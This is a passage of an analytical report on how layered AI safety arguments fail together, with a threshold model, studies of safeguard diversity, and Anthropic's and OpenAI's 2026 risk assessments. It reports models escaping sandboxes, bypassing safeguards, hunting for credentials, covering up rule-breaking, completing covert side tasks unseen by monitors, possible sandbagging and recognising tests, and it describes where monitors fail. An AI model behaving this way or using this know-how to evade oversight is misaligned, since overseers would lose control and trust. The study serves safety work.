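The term β × *p* covers shared causes, and the squared term covers separate failures that coincide. Suppose two pumps each fail 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures have a shared cause. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a 0.01% chance that both fail, but the formula gives about 0.11%, eleven times as much. Adding a third identical pump would lower the chance that all of them fail only to about 0.10%, because the shared causes would remain.

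Engineers once hoped to keep programs from failing together by having different people write the same program independently. The computer scientists Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 programs written independently from one specification. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem.

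Eckhardt and Lee had already explained in theory how this can happen even when nobody copies anybody else. Ghanem writes their result for a builder who may introduce a flaw and a checker who may miss it:

P(a flaw escapes) = average flaw rate × average miss rate + covariance of the two rates

The covariance is positive when builder and checker tend to fail on the same inputs. Suppose each fails on 1% of easy inputs and 19% of hard ones, and half of all inputs are hard. Both have an average failure rate of 10%, so multiplying the two rates predicts that 1% of flaws escape. The formula gives 1.8%, almost all from the hard inputs. Ghanem expects a larger covariance when builder and checker are AI models trained on much the same data. In two 2026 preprints that Ghanem cites, researchers repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents and found substantial common failure.

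### A threshold model

Inability arguments have a shared cause of their own, which is the ability of the model they describe. Each of the three arguments (that the model cannot do the harm, evade its monitor or leave its enclosure) holds only up to some level of ability. Let *t*ᵢ be the distance from the model's ability at the last test to the level at which argument *i* fails, and let *G* be the growth in ability since that test. Argument *i* holds while *G* is below *t*ᵢ. All the arguments have failed once *G* passes the highest threshold, so

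P(all fail) = P(*G* > highest *t*ᵢ)

Any growth in capability that invalidates the strongest argument has already invalidated the others, so the chance that all of them fail equals the chance that the strongest one fails.

In this example with invented numbers, the thresholds lie 6, 8 and 10 points above the tested level, and growth follows a normal distribution with a mean of 4 points and a standard deviation of 3. The table also gives the results if there is a one-in-ten chance of a jump, in which case growth averages 12 points with the same standard deviation.

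| | Passes 6 points | Passes 8 points | Passes 10 points | The three chances multiplied | True chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary growth only | 25% | 9% | 2.3% | 0.05% | 2.3% |
| One-in-ten chance of a jump | 32% | 17% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 9.5% |

With ordinary growth, a developer who multiplied the three arguments' separate chances of failure would expect all three to fail together about once in 1,900 test intervals. The true rate is once in 44, some 43 times higher. Allowing for a jump raises the joint chance to about 9.5%, and nearly four fifths of that comes from the jump. The result depends mostly on how likely jumps are, and a few years of steady growth provide little evidence about that.

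In this model, strengthening a weaker argument does not lower the chance that all the arguments fail together. If the developer raises the weakest argument's threshold from 6 points to 10, the multiplied estimate falls elevenfold, but the true joint chance stays at 2.3%. Raising the highest threshold from 10 points to 12 cuts the joint chance to 0.4% with ordinary growth, but only from 9.5% to 5.3% if a jump is possible.

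A shared cause has the advantage of making it less likely that any argument fails. In the example, at least one fails 25% of the time, compared with 34% if the same three chances were independent. Developers would therefore see more intervals in which nothing went wrong, and might become more confident in safeguards that tend to fail together.

### A bad test hides the other failures

Developers also use capability tests to decide when to strengthen monitoring and containment. If a test misses a gain in ability, the developer relies on a false inability argument and gets no warning that the other arguments may no longer hold.

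An error in the test can do as much damage as a jump. Suppose the testers fail to bring out the model's full ability and score it 3 points too low. The thresholds are then really 3, 5 and 7 points away, and with ordinary growth the chance that all three arguments fail is 16% instead of 2.3%. Better monitoring would reduce that chance only if it raised the highest threshold, and the developer would have no obvious reason to improve the monitoring.

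An accurate test gives information about all three arguments. If a jump is possible, the chance that all three have failed is 9.5% before the test, and it rises to 29% if the test shows only that growth has passed 6 points. A developer who learns that the weakest argument has failed therefore has good reason to doubt the others before testing them directly.

### Where the model is too simple

A model's abilities can improve at different rates. It might become much better at hacking but still plan poorly when it doesn't write its plan down. To represent this, each argument can depend on a different kind of ability, which grows with the same mean and spread as before but is only partly correlated with the others.

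| Correlation between the abilities | Chance that all three arguments fail | Compared with multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05% | the same |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | about 16 times higher |
| 0.8 | 1.8% | about 35 times higher |
| 1 | 2.3% | about 43 times higher |

Even a moderate correlation makes it badly misleading to multiply the layers' separate chances of failure, but strengthening a weak layer becomes useful again. At a correlation of 0.5, raising the lowest threshold from 6 points to 10 cuts the chance that all the layers fail together from 0.8% to just under 0.3%. This is roughly a threefold reduction, compared with the elevenfold reduction that multiplication would give.

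The real correlation is unknown. Reliability at each step helps with almost any long task, and training in programming can also improve hacking, which suggests that the correlation is high. AISI's finding that newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks is evidence against this. The correlation may also depend on the source of the gain. A better general model probably improves all three abilities, while a debugger built into a scaffold might improve hacking and leave the others nearly unchanged.

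The thresholds can also move. Even if the model stays the same, an enclosure becomes easier to escape when someone misconfigures a service and harder when an engineer fixes it. The thresholds can also be far apart. In OpenAI's September escape, containment failed but monitoring still worked, and a person began reviewing the alert within three minutes, according to Business Today. Defence in depth should work this way, but we can't tell from one incident how much more capable the model would have had to be to evade the monitor too.

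The most serious objection is that better models also help defenders. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. There is already evidence that they can help. Ghanem cites the final round of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Working without human help, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted vulnerabilities and produced accepted patches for 68% of those they found. They also found 18 unknown flaws in real open-source software and patched 11 of them.

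In the threshold model, better defence raises the thresholds as ability grows. If defences fully kept up with ability, growth would be harmless. If the developer could raise the highest threshold by only one point for every four points of growth, the chance of joint failure would fall from 2.3% to 0.1% with ordinary growth, and from 9.5% to 3.4% when a jump is possible.

The benefit depends on timing, because a model in training may gain an ability before anyone can assign that model to security work. It also depends on whether the defending model shares the blind spots of the model it guards against. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, which weakens the case for using one model to oversee another.

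### Shared weaknesses in alignment training

OpenAI has partly moved to arguing that a model is unwilling to do harm. This argument can hold even for a highly capable model, but only if the training method works, and a capability jump may make that method fail.

Dung and Mai compare seven alignment techniques, which are ways to make an AI system behave as its developers intend, against seven conditions that might cause a technique to fail. One condition is extreme or sudden growth in ability. They consider four of the techniques vulnerable to it:

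- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback:** People rate a model's answers. This breaks down once the model's work is too advanced for them to judge.
- **Reinforcement learning from AI feedback:** Another model does the rating. Dung and Mai know of no demonstration that this works when the rater is much weaker than the model it rates.
- **Weak-to-strong generalisation:** A weaker system supervises the training of a stronger one. After a large jump, the current generation may be too weak to supervise the next.
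- **Debate:** Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, who may eventually be unable to follow the argument.

These techniques fail for different reasons. Human feedback and debate have trouble with highly capable models, however gradually those models improved. The other two have trouble with large jumps in capability between generations, so smaller jumps could keep them working.

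Dung and Mai think two techniques would still work after a capability jump. Representation engineering finds and changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and they expect it to work at any level of ability. In iterated amplification, a person breaks hard tasks into easier ones, and so largely controls which skills the system learns. The seventh technique, Scientist AI, is a proposed system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai leave its vulnerability to jumps open in their table but count it as vulnerable in their discussion.

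Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation take the fewest resources to add to current training, but they share almost all their failure conditions. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, because each covers most of the other's weaknesses, but nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model. Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning about published work, not by running experiments, and call them highly exploratory. They also left out monitoring and capability tests. Their analysis still gives developers reason to doubt that moving from arguments that a model "cannot" cause harm to arguments that it "will not" avoids a common cause of failure.

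### Measurements of layered defences

Two studies from 2026 measured whether real layers of defence against dangerous actions or requests fail together. They test the multiplication argument but don't directly test claims of inability.

Yang studied gates, which check each action an AI agent proposes before it runs. The dataset had 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block. One gate was a set of 174 fixed rules that search the text of an action for known patterns. The others were language models acting as judges.

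A rule set that missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and a judge that missed 10.5% together missed 7 of the 560, or 1.3%. Multiplication predicts 1.4%, so their failures were close to independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% together missed 29, or 5.2%, where multiplication predicts 1.1%. Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

*n* = ln(share that every layer misses) / ln(*g*)

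Here *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, and two independent layers give *n* = 2. Under a stricter count, which also treats referring an action to a person for review as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to about 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers. The rules plus one judge were equivalent to about 1.9 to 2.1. By the same formula, the three arguments in the worked example are equivalent to 1.5 independent layers with ordinary growth.

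Yang also found that a gate's accuracy when tested alone is a poor guide to how much it adds to the other gates. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught no dangerous actions that three judges together had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of dangerous actions on its own but caught a few that the judges had missed.

Rules and judges failed almost independently in the study, but nobody was trying to get past them. On a separate set of actions in areas the rules did not target, the rule set missed 53%, and the overlap between its misses and the judges' was about midway between independence and complete overlap. An attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. A more capable model is more likely to work out such an action, so the near-independence may not hold after a capability jump.

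Alotaibi and Ahmed did use adaptive attackers in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026). They put seven safeguards around two older open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b-chat, and tried to make the models comply with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a separate model that classifies requests and answers, detectors that read the target model's internal activity, and a simple statistical check of the text. For each safeguard, they ran an automated search for wordings that would get past it.

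If two safeguards let the same requests through, they might share a weakness, or the attack might succeed easily on those requests anyway. To tell these apart, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack on Vicuna twice with no safeguard. The two runs' successes had a correlation of 0.62 across requests. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a detectably higher correlation. Adjusting for each request's ease reduced the association by 71% among pairs that did not include the separate classifying model. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment did not establish that similarities in how they work were the cause.

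The strength of a single layer also varied with the attacker. The classifying model cut the success rate of one attack from 74% to 3%, but a different kind of attack succeeded 19% of the time with far less searching. One detector separated ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones well but blocked none of the prompts that the search had altered. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the combined safeguards, every comparison precise enough to tell showed more attacks getting through than the separate measurements had implied.

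Neither experiment raised the attacking model's ability step by step while holding the defences fixed, so the correlations in the threshold model remain unmeasured. The two studies do show that a developer cannot multiply the layers' failure rates without first measuring how often the layers fail together. Yang's study also suggests that adding a different kind of layer helps more than adding another copy of a good one, though this may not hold once somebody attacks both.

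### Safeguards that a stronger model does not weaken

A safeguard could avoid failing with the others if it worked regardless of how capable the AI model was. In the threshold model, its *t*ᵢ would be too high for any plausible growth in capability to reach. Few safeguards meet this condition entirely, but several have parts that do.

The simplest safeguard is a missing connection, because even a very capable model cannot send data down a cable that nobody has installed. OpenAI's offline training environment moves towards this design, although its remaining connections still depend on software. Removing permissions and secrets works similarly, because an agent that escapes cannot steal a password that is not there.

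Formal verification, which mathematically proves that software has a stated property, can provide another kind of independence. Ghanem argues that it does not share the blind spots of a model that wrote the software. The same is true of deterministic tools that apply fixed checks, but both methods help only with the kinds of fault they cover. Neither can correct a bad specification. For example, the specification for OpenAI's package service did not require the service to keep its users apart.

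Some designs protect the evidence even if a model later gains control of other systems. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's September training guidelines recommend keeping records of agents' activity in write-once storage, which nobody can edit afterwards. Such records cannot stop the first harmful act, and they are complete only if the model cannot act outside the system that makes them.

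The guidelines also advise developers not to let automated graders see a model's step-by-step reasoning, because grading it could teach the model to hide its plans. Withholding the reasoning keeps a mistake in alignment training from also damaging monitoring, though it doesn't make either safeguard stronger.

People could provide independent judgement, but only in some roles. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who reads a machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it, and that people have shared biases too. Ghanem reserves three functions for people: deciding what a system is supposed to do, being accountable for it, and stopping it as a last resort.

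Another approach is to limit the capability jumps that could make these arguments fail together. In a November 30 essay, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the criteria for the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI wants to base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations.

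A rule like this would protect all three inability arguments at once because it acts on growth rather than on any one layer. But OpenAI's Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity probably wouldn't reflect gains from better scaffolding either. The other evaluations would have to detect those jumps, and they have the weaknesses of any capability test.

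### OpenAI's four layers

In November 2026, OpenAI described its defence in depth as four layers: model alignment, sandboxing, blocking safeguards and monitoring. The table separates the part of each layer that depends on the model being weak from the part that would still hold for a stronger model.

| Layer | What depends on the model being weak | What a stronger model would not change |
|---|---|---|
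| Model alignment | Raters who can judge its work, and tests that it cannot see through | Good behaviour, if training has really produced it |
| Sandboxing | Software barriers whose flaws the model cannot find | Connections and secrets that are absent |
| Blocking safeguards | Filters that must recognise a disguised danger | Permissions that nobody has granted |
| Monitoring | A monitor that can follow the model's reasoning and actions | Records that the model cannot alter |

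By this standard, OpenAI's four kinds of safeguard probably amount to far fewer than four independent ones. Alignment differs most from the others, because a model that would not try to escape does not need to be contained. Alignment is also the hardest to check, since a capable model could behave well only when it detects signs of a test. OpenAI's own findings suggest that monitoring is the most vulnerable to a capability jump.

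OpenAI takes the Hugging Face attack as evidence that a developer cannot rely on sandboxing alone to restrain a highly capable model. OpenAI's new environment is safer because an agent has to get through several barriers. But most of them are software, and the skill that defeats one is likely to help with the next, so multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the chance that an agent gets through them all.

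OpenAI also relies on each layer to different degrees at different stages. During research, it relies heavily on containment. Once a model enters internal use, staff may give it access to more of the internet and more of the company's messages, code and infrastructure. OpenAI then depends more on alignment, system-level protections and live monitoring. Inside the company, containment is therefore loosest when the model has access to some of the company's most valuable systems, and less protection remains if monitoring fails at that stage.

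OpenAI has added a system called Control Room, which can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. It is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it does not depend on each experiment having its own working off switch. This addresses the failure in September, when the automatic stop did not work. A more capable model would not make the switch slower unless it had gained control of that infrastructure or copied itself elsewhere. But the switch still depends on monitoring, because no person or automatic system will order a stop if the monitor misses the behaviour.

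## Has one new model weakened several inability arguments at once?

Claude Mythos Preview led Anthropic to lose confidence in several inability arguments at the same time, though most of them were weakened, not shown to be false. Two documents that Anthropic published on April 7, 2026 show how it revised its safety arguments because of this model. The *System Card* (2026) describes the model's abilities and behaviour. The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses the risk that the model, acting on its own inside the company, would do something that leads to serious harm later.

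### Was Mythos Preview a jump?

Anthropic tracks progress with its own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. It fits one straight line to the scores of its best models up to a chosen date and another to the scores after that date. Anthropic tried three dates and found that the second line was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the first.

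The estimate is rough because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure Mythos Preview precisely, and a different choice of benchmarks could change the result. Anthropic does not know whether the faster pace will continue. It attributes the gain to particular advances by human researchers, not to help from earlier AI models, but it has not published the details.

Others doubt that the model broke the trend. When METR added the model to its chart of time horizons in May, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was close to trend and the alarm was unjustified. The writer Benjamin Todd reported that outside analysts also placed it on trend on Epoch's public index, although Epoch had not released an official score. But he noted that on Anthropic's version of the index, shown in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos Preview represented about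 six months of progress in 2.2 months. That is 2.7 times the usual pace, well inside Anthropic's range. One of Todd's readers replied that both results use the same data from Anthropic. If so, neither is an independent check on the other.

This dispute is about the speed of general progress. Anthropic's reaction is a better guide than any index to whether the gain was larger than its safety arguments had allowed for. Anthropic judged the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview to be larger than the gaps between earlier releases, and it gave less weight to an argument that depended on a small gap.

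### What the model could do without interference

The risk update considers six ways in which a model might do lasting damage inside Anthropic:

- doing deliberately poor work across much of the company's safety research
- undermining a few important experiments
- planting security flaws in code for later models to use
- corrupting the training data of later models
- copying itself to outside computers and operating there
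- running on the company's own computers without monitoring

Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview may be able to do every task these harms would require, if it had enough computation, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. The company therefore does not generally argue that the model is too weak to cause them. But it still argues that the model could not do these tasks covertly and without practice. Some weaker claims of inability also remain. For example, Anthropic thinks that running a self-sufficient copy of the model outside the company is near or beyond the limits of its abilities.

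Another claim of inability in the system card is that Mythos Preview cannot speed up AI research enough to compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic could no longer support this claim with its automated tests, because the model passed every threshold equivalent to four or eight hours of human work, and passed the 40-hour threshold on two thirds of the tasks that had one. Anthropic relied mainly on its staff's daily experience that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. It holds this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model".

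It also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a similar survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the sample size. The review covers only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but the sample of 18 is also small.

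The new model changed less for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic still argues that Mythos Preview cannot give major help with new kinds of weapon, because experts found it weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. For known weapons, Anthropic finds it hard to be confident that the model is unable to help, and relies on filters and restricted access. It had already taken that approach with some earlier models, so Mythos Preview did not cause the inability argument for known weapons to fail.

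### The argument from earlier models

A developer can also argue that a new model is probably safe because its predecessors were. In Anthropic's version, the argument has four steps:

1. Opus 4.6 and earlier models were too weak to hide a consistent set of harmful goals across a very large amount of use.
2. Nobody saw signs of such goals after those models were released.
3. Anthropic's way of developing models therefore tends not to produce them.
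4. Mythos Preview came from a similar process, so it probably lacks them too.

The first three steps concern older models and still hold after the jump in capability. The fourth depends on the new model being similar to the old ones, so Anthropic gives the argument less weight than before. The company also has less confidence in its experiments with deliberately misaligned models, because those used versions of Claude Sonnet 4, a much less capable model. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* calls the argument weak and notes that Anthropic largely admits this.

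Time alone may not restore the argument. To use Mythos Preview's clean record as evidence that its successor is trustworthy, a developer would first have to show that Mythos Preview was too weak to hide harmful goals. As models get better at secrecy, a clean record provides less evidence about their goals.

### Secret side tasks

SHADE-Arena gives a model an ordinary job and a secret side task, and tests whether it can complete the side task without a monitor noticing. Anthropic found that when models wrote a long chain of thought, which gives the monitor more to read, the rate of undetected success rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes this as "a modest but notable change" in the model's ability to control what it writes.

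The risk from a 3.8% rate depends on what happens after a failed attempt. If attempts were independent and nobody intervened, 20 attempts would give about a 54% chance of at least one undetected success. But many of the other attempts would probably be visible, and a company that noticed one could stop the rest.

Other tests showed no clear gain. On Minimal-LinuxBench, a private test that Anthropic considers closer to its staff's real work, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the setting. No recent model could reliably keep a password secret through long conversations, and Mythos Preview did worse at this than Opus 4.6.

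Anthropic also told the model to attempt a side task only when it was confident of success. With the most effective instructions, it attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded undetected about 35% of the time. The same instructions lowered its success rate on Minimal-LinuxBench, so the higher rate on SHADE-Arena may have been a coincidence.

Anthropic lists three limits to these results. None of the tests closely matches the harmful acts it is worried about. The secret appears in the model's instructions, which may make it harder to keep than a goal the model already had. Anthropic also did not fine-tune the model for these tasks, so it cannot rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The second and third limits could make Mythos Preview look worse at secrecy than it is. In a separate check for sandbagging, the model once chose a lower-scoring piece of work so that it would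 look less suspicious. Anthropic still considers sandbagging on the secrecy tests unlikely, because the results fit a plausible pattern across generations of models.

Greater general ability may not be the only reason for the change. A technical error allowed the software that assigned rewards to read the model's chain of thought in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. This could have taught the model to leave things out of its reasoning, although Anthropic doesn't know whether it did. The same error affected the training of Opus 4.6.

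### Sandboxes, blocking and monitoring

When Anthropic's staff give Mythos Preview the most autonomy, the company uses either a sandbox or a classifier that blocks risky actions. Anthropic thinks the model could probably bypass at least one of these measures, since it had already bypassed earlier versions of them to do harmless things. The company had not tested either measure against the six kinds of damage. Anthropic still expects them to reduce the risk slightly and make it harder for the model to avoid detection.

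According to Anthropic's system card, outside testers found that an early version of Mythos Preview was very good at escaping sandboxes with known flaws or set-up mistakes. It found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date software. The difference matters to Anthropic because its own sandboxes may sometimes be misconfigured. These results understate what the model could do with more computation.

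Monitoring at Anthropic mostly happens after the model has acted, so it mainly helps against reversible damage. A member of METR's staff spent three weeks trying to get past the system. By Anthropic's scoring, the monitor in use when it wrote the report largely withstood 7.5 out of 10 human attack strategies, compared with 5 for the previous monitor. Both monitors caught about 0% of attacks that used the best strategy.

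Anthropic does not think Mythos Preview could reliably exploit such weaknesses, because the model does not know about them and cannot make repeated attempts while seeing how the monitor responds. The company acknowledges that its protection relies significantly on "security by obscurity". The argument therefore depends partly on what the model knows, and leaked information about the weaknesses could defeat it even if the model became no more capable.

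Anthropic also expects that a model which attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitor another chance. It supports this with a calculation for a model that has many independent opportunities and attacks at the rate that maximizes the chance of exactly one attack. That model would still attack either never or at least twice about 63% of the time. But this figure includes the 37% of cases with no attack. When there is at least one attack, the chance of a second is only 42%. Repeated attacks become likely only if the model attacks more often than in this calculation.

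### Two assessments that share a test

To estimate the overall risk, Anthropic assesses two things separately:

P(harm) = P(the model attempts it) × P(the attempt succeeds, given that the model makes one)

The alignment assessment addresses the first factor, and the assessment of monitoring and security addresses the second. Anthropic describes its sources of evidence as "often independent", but it lists its tests of covert capability as evidence for both assessments.

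These tests support the alignment assessment's claim that a model with harmful goals would have revealed them, and the monitoring assessment's claim that Anthropic would notice a harmful act. Both claims become weaker if the tests underestimate how well the model can keep a secret. The review of training data has a similar weakness, because Anthropic assumes that, at current levels of ability, the worst kinds of misalignment would leave visible signs in that data.

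To illustrate with an invented number, suppose there is a 5% chance that the model is much better at secrecy than its tests indicate.

| | Chance of an attempt | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests are accurate (95% likely) | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Tests miss the ability (5% likely) | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Averaging each column, then multiplying | 1.45% | 8.75% | 0.13% |
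| True average of the two cases | | | 0.45% |

Treating the two factors as unrelated understates the risk by a factor of about 3.5. Nearly 90% of the true risk comes from the unlikely case in which the tests are wrong. Anthropic doesn't publish such numbers, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect is in its own estimate. The threshold model has the same kind of dependence, but here the shared cause is an error in one set of tests.

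The two assessments have some independent support. Anthropic trained a model to put flaws into code only under unusual conditions, then examined it as it would a new release. The alignment audit missed the problem, but the monitoring system caught the harmful behaviour. But the model had not been trained to conceal what it was doing, so the exercise provides little evidence about a model that is good at secrecy.

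### Why Anthropic called the risk very low

Anthropic concludes that the risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models". It has moderate confidence that Mythos Preview would not attempt any of the six kinds of damage, and it expects monitoring to produce evidence of most flagrant attempts. Anthropic found no sign of consistent harmful goals in alignment tests or real internal use. The model sometimes ignored instructions in order to finish a task. In fewer than two in a million outputs, it was dishonest about this or tried to make it harder to notice.

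Anthropic also rates the strength of its individual reasons for thinking each kind of damage is unlikely. Of the 21 ratings in its summary, 11 are "moderate", 10 are "weak" and none is "strong". Its low overall estimate therefore comes from combining several imperfect protections.

The risk went up even though Anthropic considers Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by almost every measure. A more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves, and people give it more freedom because it usually behaves well. Anthropic says it must improve its safeguards faster than before to keep the risk low.

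Anthropic's own experience gives some reason for caution. It held its first 24-hour alignment review before allowing widespread internal use of an early version of the model on February 24, and that version passed. During later testing and use, early versions searched for login credentials they were not supposed to have and, in rare cases, covered up their own rule-breaking. Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it first deployed them. It has not seen such severe behaviour in the final version.

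### Outside criticism

Critics disagree about whether Anthropic makes the model sound too safe or too powerful. Wiblin (2026), in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, warns that the model knows when it is being tested and can obscure its thoughts at will. The claim about obscuring its thoughts is stronger than Anthropic's results support, because the model usually failed when asked to carry out a secret task. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Wiblin mostly repeats Anthropic's claims uncritically, and argues that people should read documents like Anthropic's as advertising to customers and investors. That is a fair reason to discount claims about the model's power, but it applies less to Anthropic's admissions of mistakes, which are poor advertising for a company that sells itself as careful.

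The forum user mkatavic raises a more specific objection, pointing out that better scores on alignment tests could mean that a model is either better aligned or better at hiding misalignment. Anthropic's answer depends mainly on its claim that Mythos Preview is bad at keeping secrets, which in turn depends on the tests that both assessments share.

Mythos Preview also often suspects that it is being tested. Transformer reports that tools for reading its internal activity found this suspicion in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, even though the model's written reasoning didn't mention it. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns associated with the suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic relies more on records of real work by its staff, where there is no test to recognise, but these records provide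 less information about extreme or unusual situations.

AISI ran its own tests and found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. This is useful evidence because it comes from outside the company. AISI does not consider it sufficient, though, because every model it tested could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked to.

### Weakened and defeated arguments

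The table shows the state of each inability argument in April 2026. An argument is defeated only if the model has done what it was claimed to be unable to do.

| What Mythos Preview supposedly could not do | Most relevant evidence | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out the tasks behind the six kinds of damage | Anthropic thinks it may be able to do all of them if unmonitored and allowed to retry | Badly weakened, and Anthropic generally does not use it |
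| Get past sandboxes and blocking measures | It had bypassed earlier versions, but found no new way out of one sound sandbox | Defeated for weak barriers, unsettled for strong ones |
| Act secretly and reliably | Undetected success rose from about 0% to about 3.8% in one test | Weakened, but Anthropic still relies on it |
| Greatly accelerate AI research | It did very well on tests but could not replace senior researchers | Weakened, and held with less confidence than before |
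| Give major help with new kinds of biological or chemical weapon | Experts found it weak at open-ended science | Still in use, with substantial uncertainty |

The same model weakened the first three arguments, as expected if all three depend on the same general ability. The secrecy results fit this explanation less well, because the model improved on one test and got worse on others. The argument that was most important to preserve also had the smallest measured change.

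### A prediction from early 2025

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research predicted that "inability arguments will fail over the next year", according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. The article dates from early 2025, so that year ended at about the time Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. In February 2026, OpenAI had also stopped using an inability argument to place GPT-5.3-Codex below its High threshold for hacking.

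Shlegeris was roughly right about the timing if "fail" means developers could no longer rely on some important inability arguments. He was too early if it means all of them would be false, since Anthropic still used several in April. The strongest evidence against particular arguments came later in 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July and Astra met the Critical threshold in September.

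In the same article, Lawrence Chan of METR predicted that developers would stop claiming that a model cannot do dangerous things and claim instead that it cannot do them while people watch it closely. Transformer reported that Chan thought the field was "not at all" ready for this change. Anthropic's case for Mythos Preview closely fits his description, but it also depends heavily on the claim that the model would not try to do dangerous things. OpenAI's later case for Astra depends heavily on the same claim.

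This change makes safety cases harder to reuse. A test that shows one model cannot do something usually gives some assurance about weaker models too. However, Anthropic warns that evidence of alignment does not automatically carry over even to a similar model, because alignment is very sensitive to the details of fine-tuning.

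## How large a margin should evaluations leave for capability growth?

A developer can protect an inability argument from capability growth by setting a trigger somewhat below the dangerous level, then strengthening its safeguards or stopping training when a model reaches that trigger. The margin between the trigger and the dangerous level is wide enough if a model that scores just under the trigger on one test cannot become dangerous before the next.

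### The margin condition

A model can cross the gap for three reasons. It may improve between tests. It may already be better than its score, because the testers did not bring out its full ability. Or the developer may have misjudged its growth or the level at which it becomes dangerous. The margin has to cover all of these together:

margin ≥ expected growth before the next test + ability that elicitation missed + allowance for error and surprise

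The developer adds the terms when measuring capability on a scale where equal steps are equal proportional gains, such as doublings of task length, and multiplies them as factors when measuring task length directly.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its 50% time horizon reaches 40 hours. Over six months (183 days), the horizon grows about 2.8-fold if it doubles every four months, and about 4.2-fold if it doubles every 89 days. Suppose also that testers get the model to only half the horizon it could reach, which adds a factor of 2, and that the developer allows a factor of 1.5 for error and surprise. The margin is then 2.8 × 2 × 1.5, or about 8.5-fold, at the slower pace and about 12.5-fold at the faster one. The table shows the horizon at which the trigger would have to be set.

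| Time between tests | Trigger if the horizon doubles every four months | Trigger if it doubles every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 11.2 hours | 10.5 hours |
| Three months | 7.9 hours | 6.5 hours |
| Six months | 4.7 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Twelve months | 1.7 hours | 0.8 hours |

Testing more often reduces only the growth factor. Even a developer that tested constantly would have to act at about 13 hours, because the other two factors still require a threefold margin.

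The factors of 2 and 1.5 are invented, and real ones may be larger. Raising the token limit made the best models' horizon on AISI's cyberattack tasks about seven times longer, so a developer that tested with the smaller limit would need a factor of about 7 for missed elicitation alone. The upper end of the confidence interval on METR's standard estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 3.5 times the estimate.

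Multiplying the worst plausible values of all the factors would be too cautious if the errors were independent, because they would seldom all occur at once. But the errors may be related. For example, a new scaffold can reveal much that earlier tests missed and also speed up capability growth before the next test.

A margin also requires a gap between a model's current capability and the dangerous level. METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is already above every trigger in the table. OpenAI has declared that Astra meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking, so a margin can no longer keep that model below that threshold.

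### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) aimed for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the level that triggered the company's tests and the level it considered dangerous. Effective compute is roughly the computation that training a model would have taken without any improvements in technique, and Anthropic planned to estimate it from measures of ability such as prediction error. The company promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run.

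In the worst case, a model falls just short of the trigger and then grows fourfold before the next test. That growth uses up 77% of the sixfold buffer on a logarithmic scale, leaving the model a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level. The remaining buffer has to cover any training that continues during the tests, as well as errors in the tests themselves.

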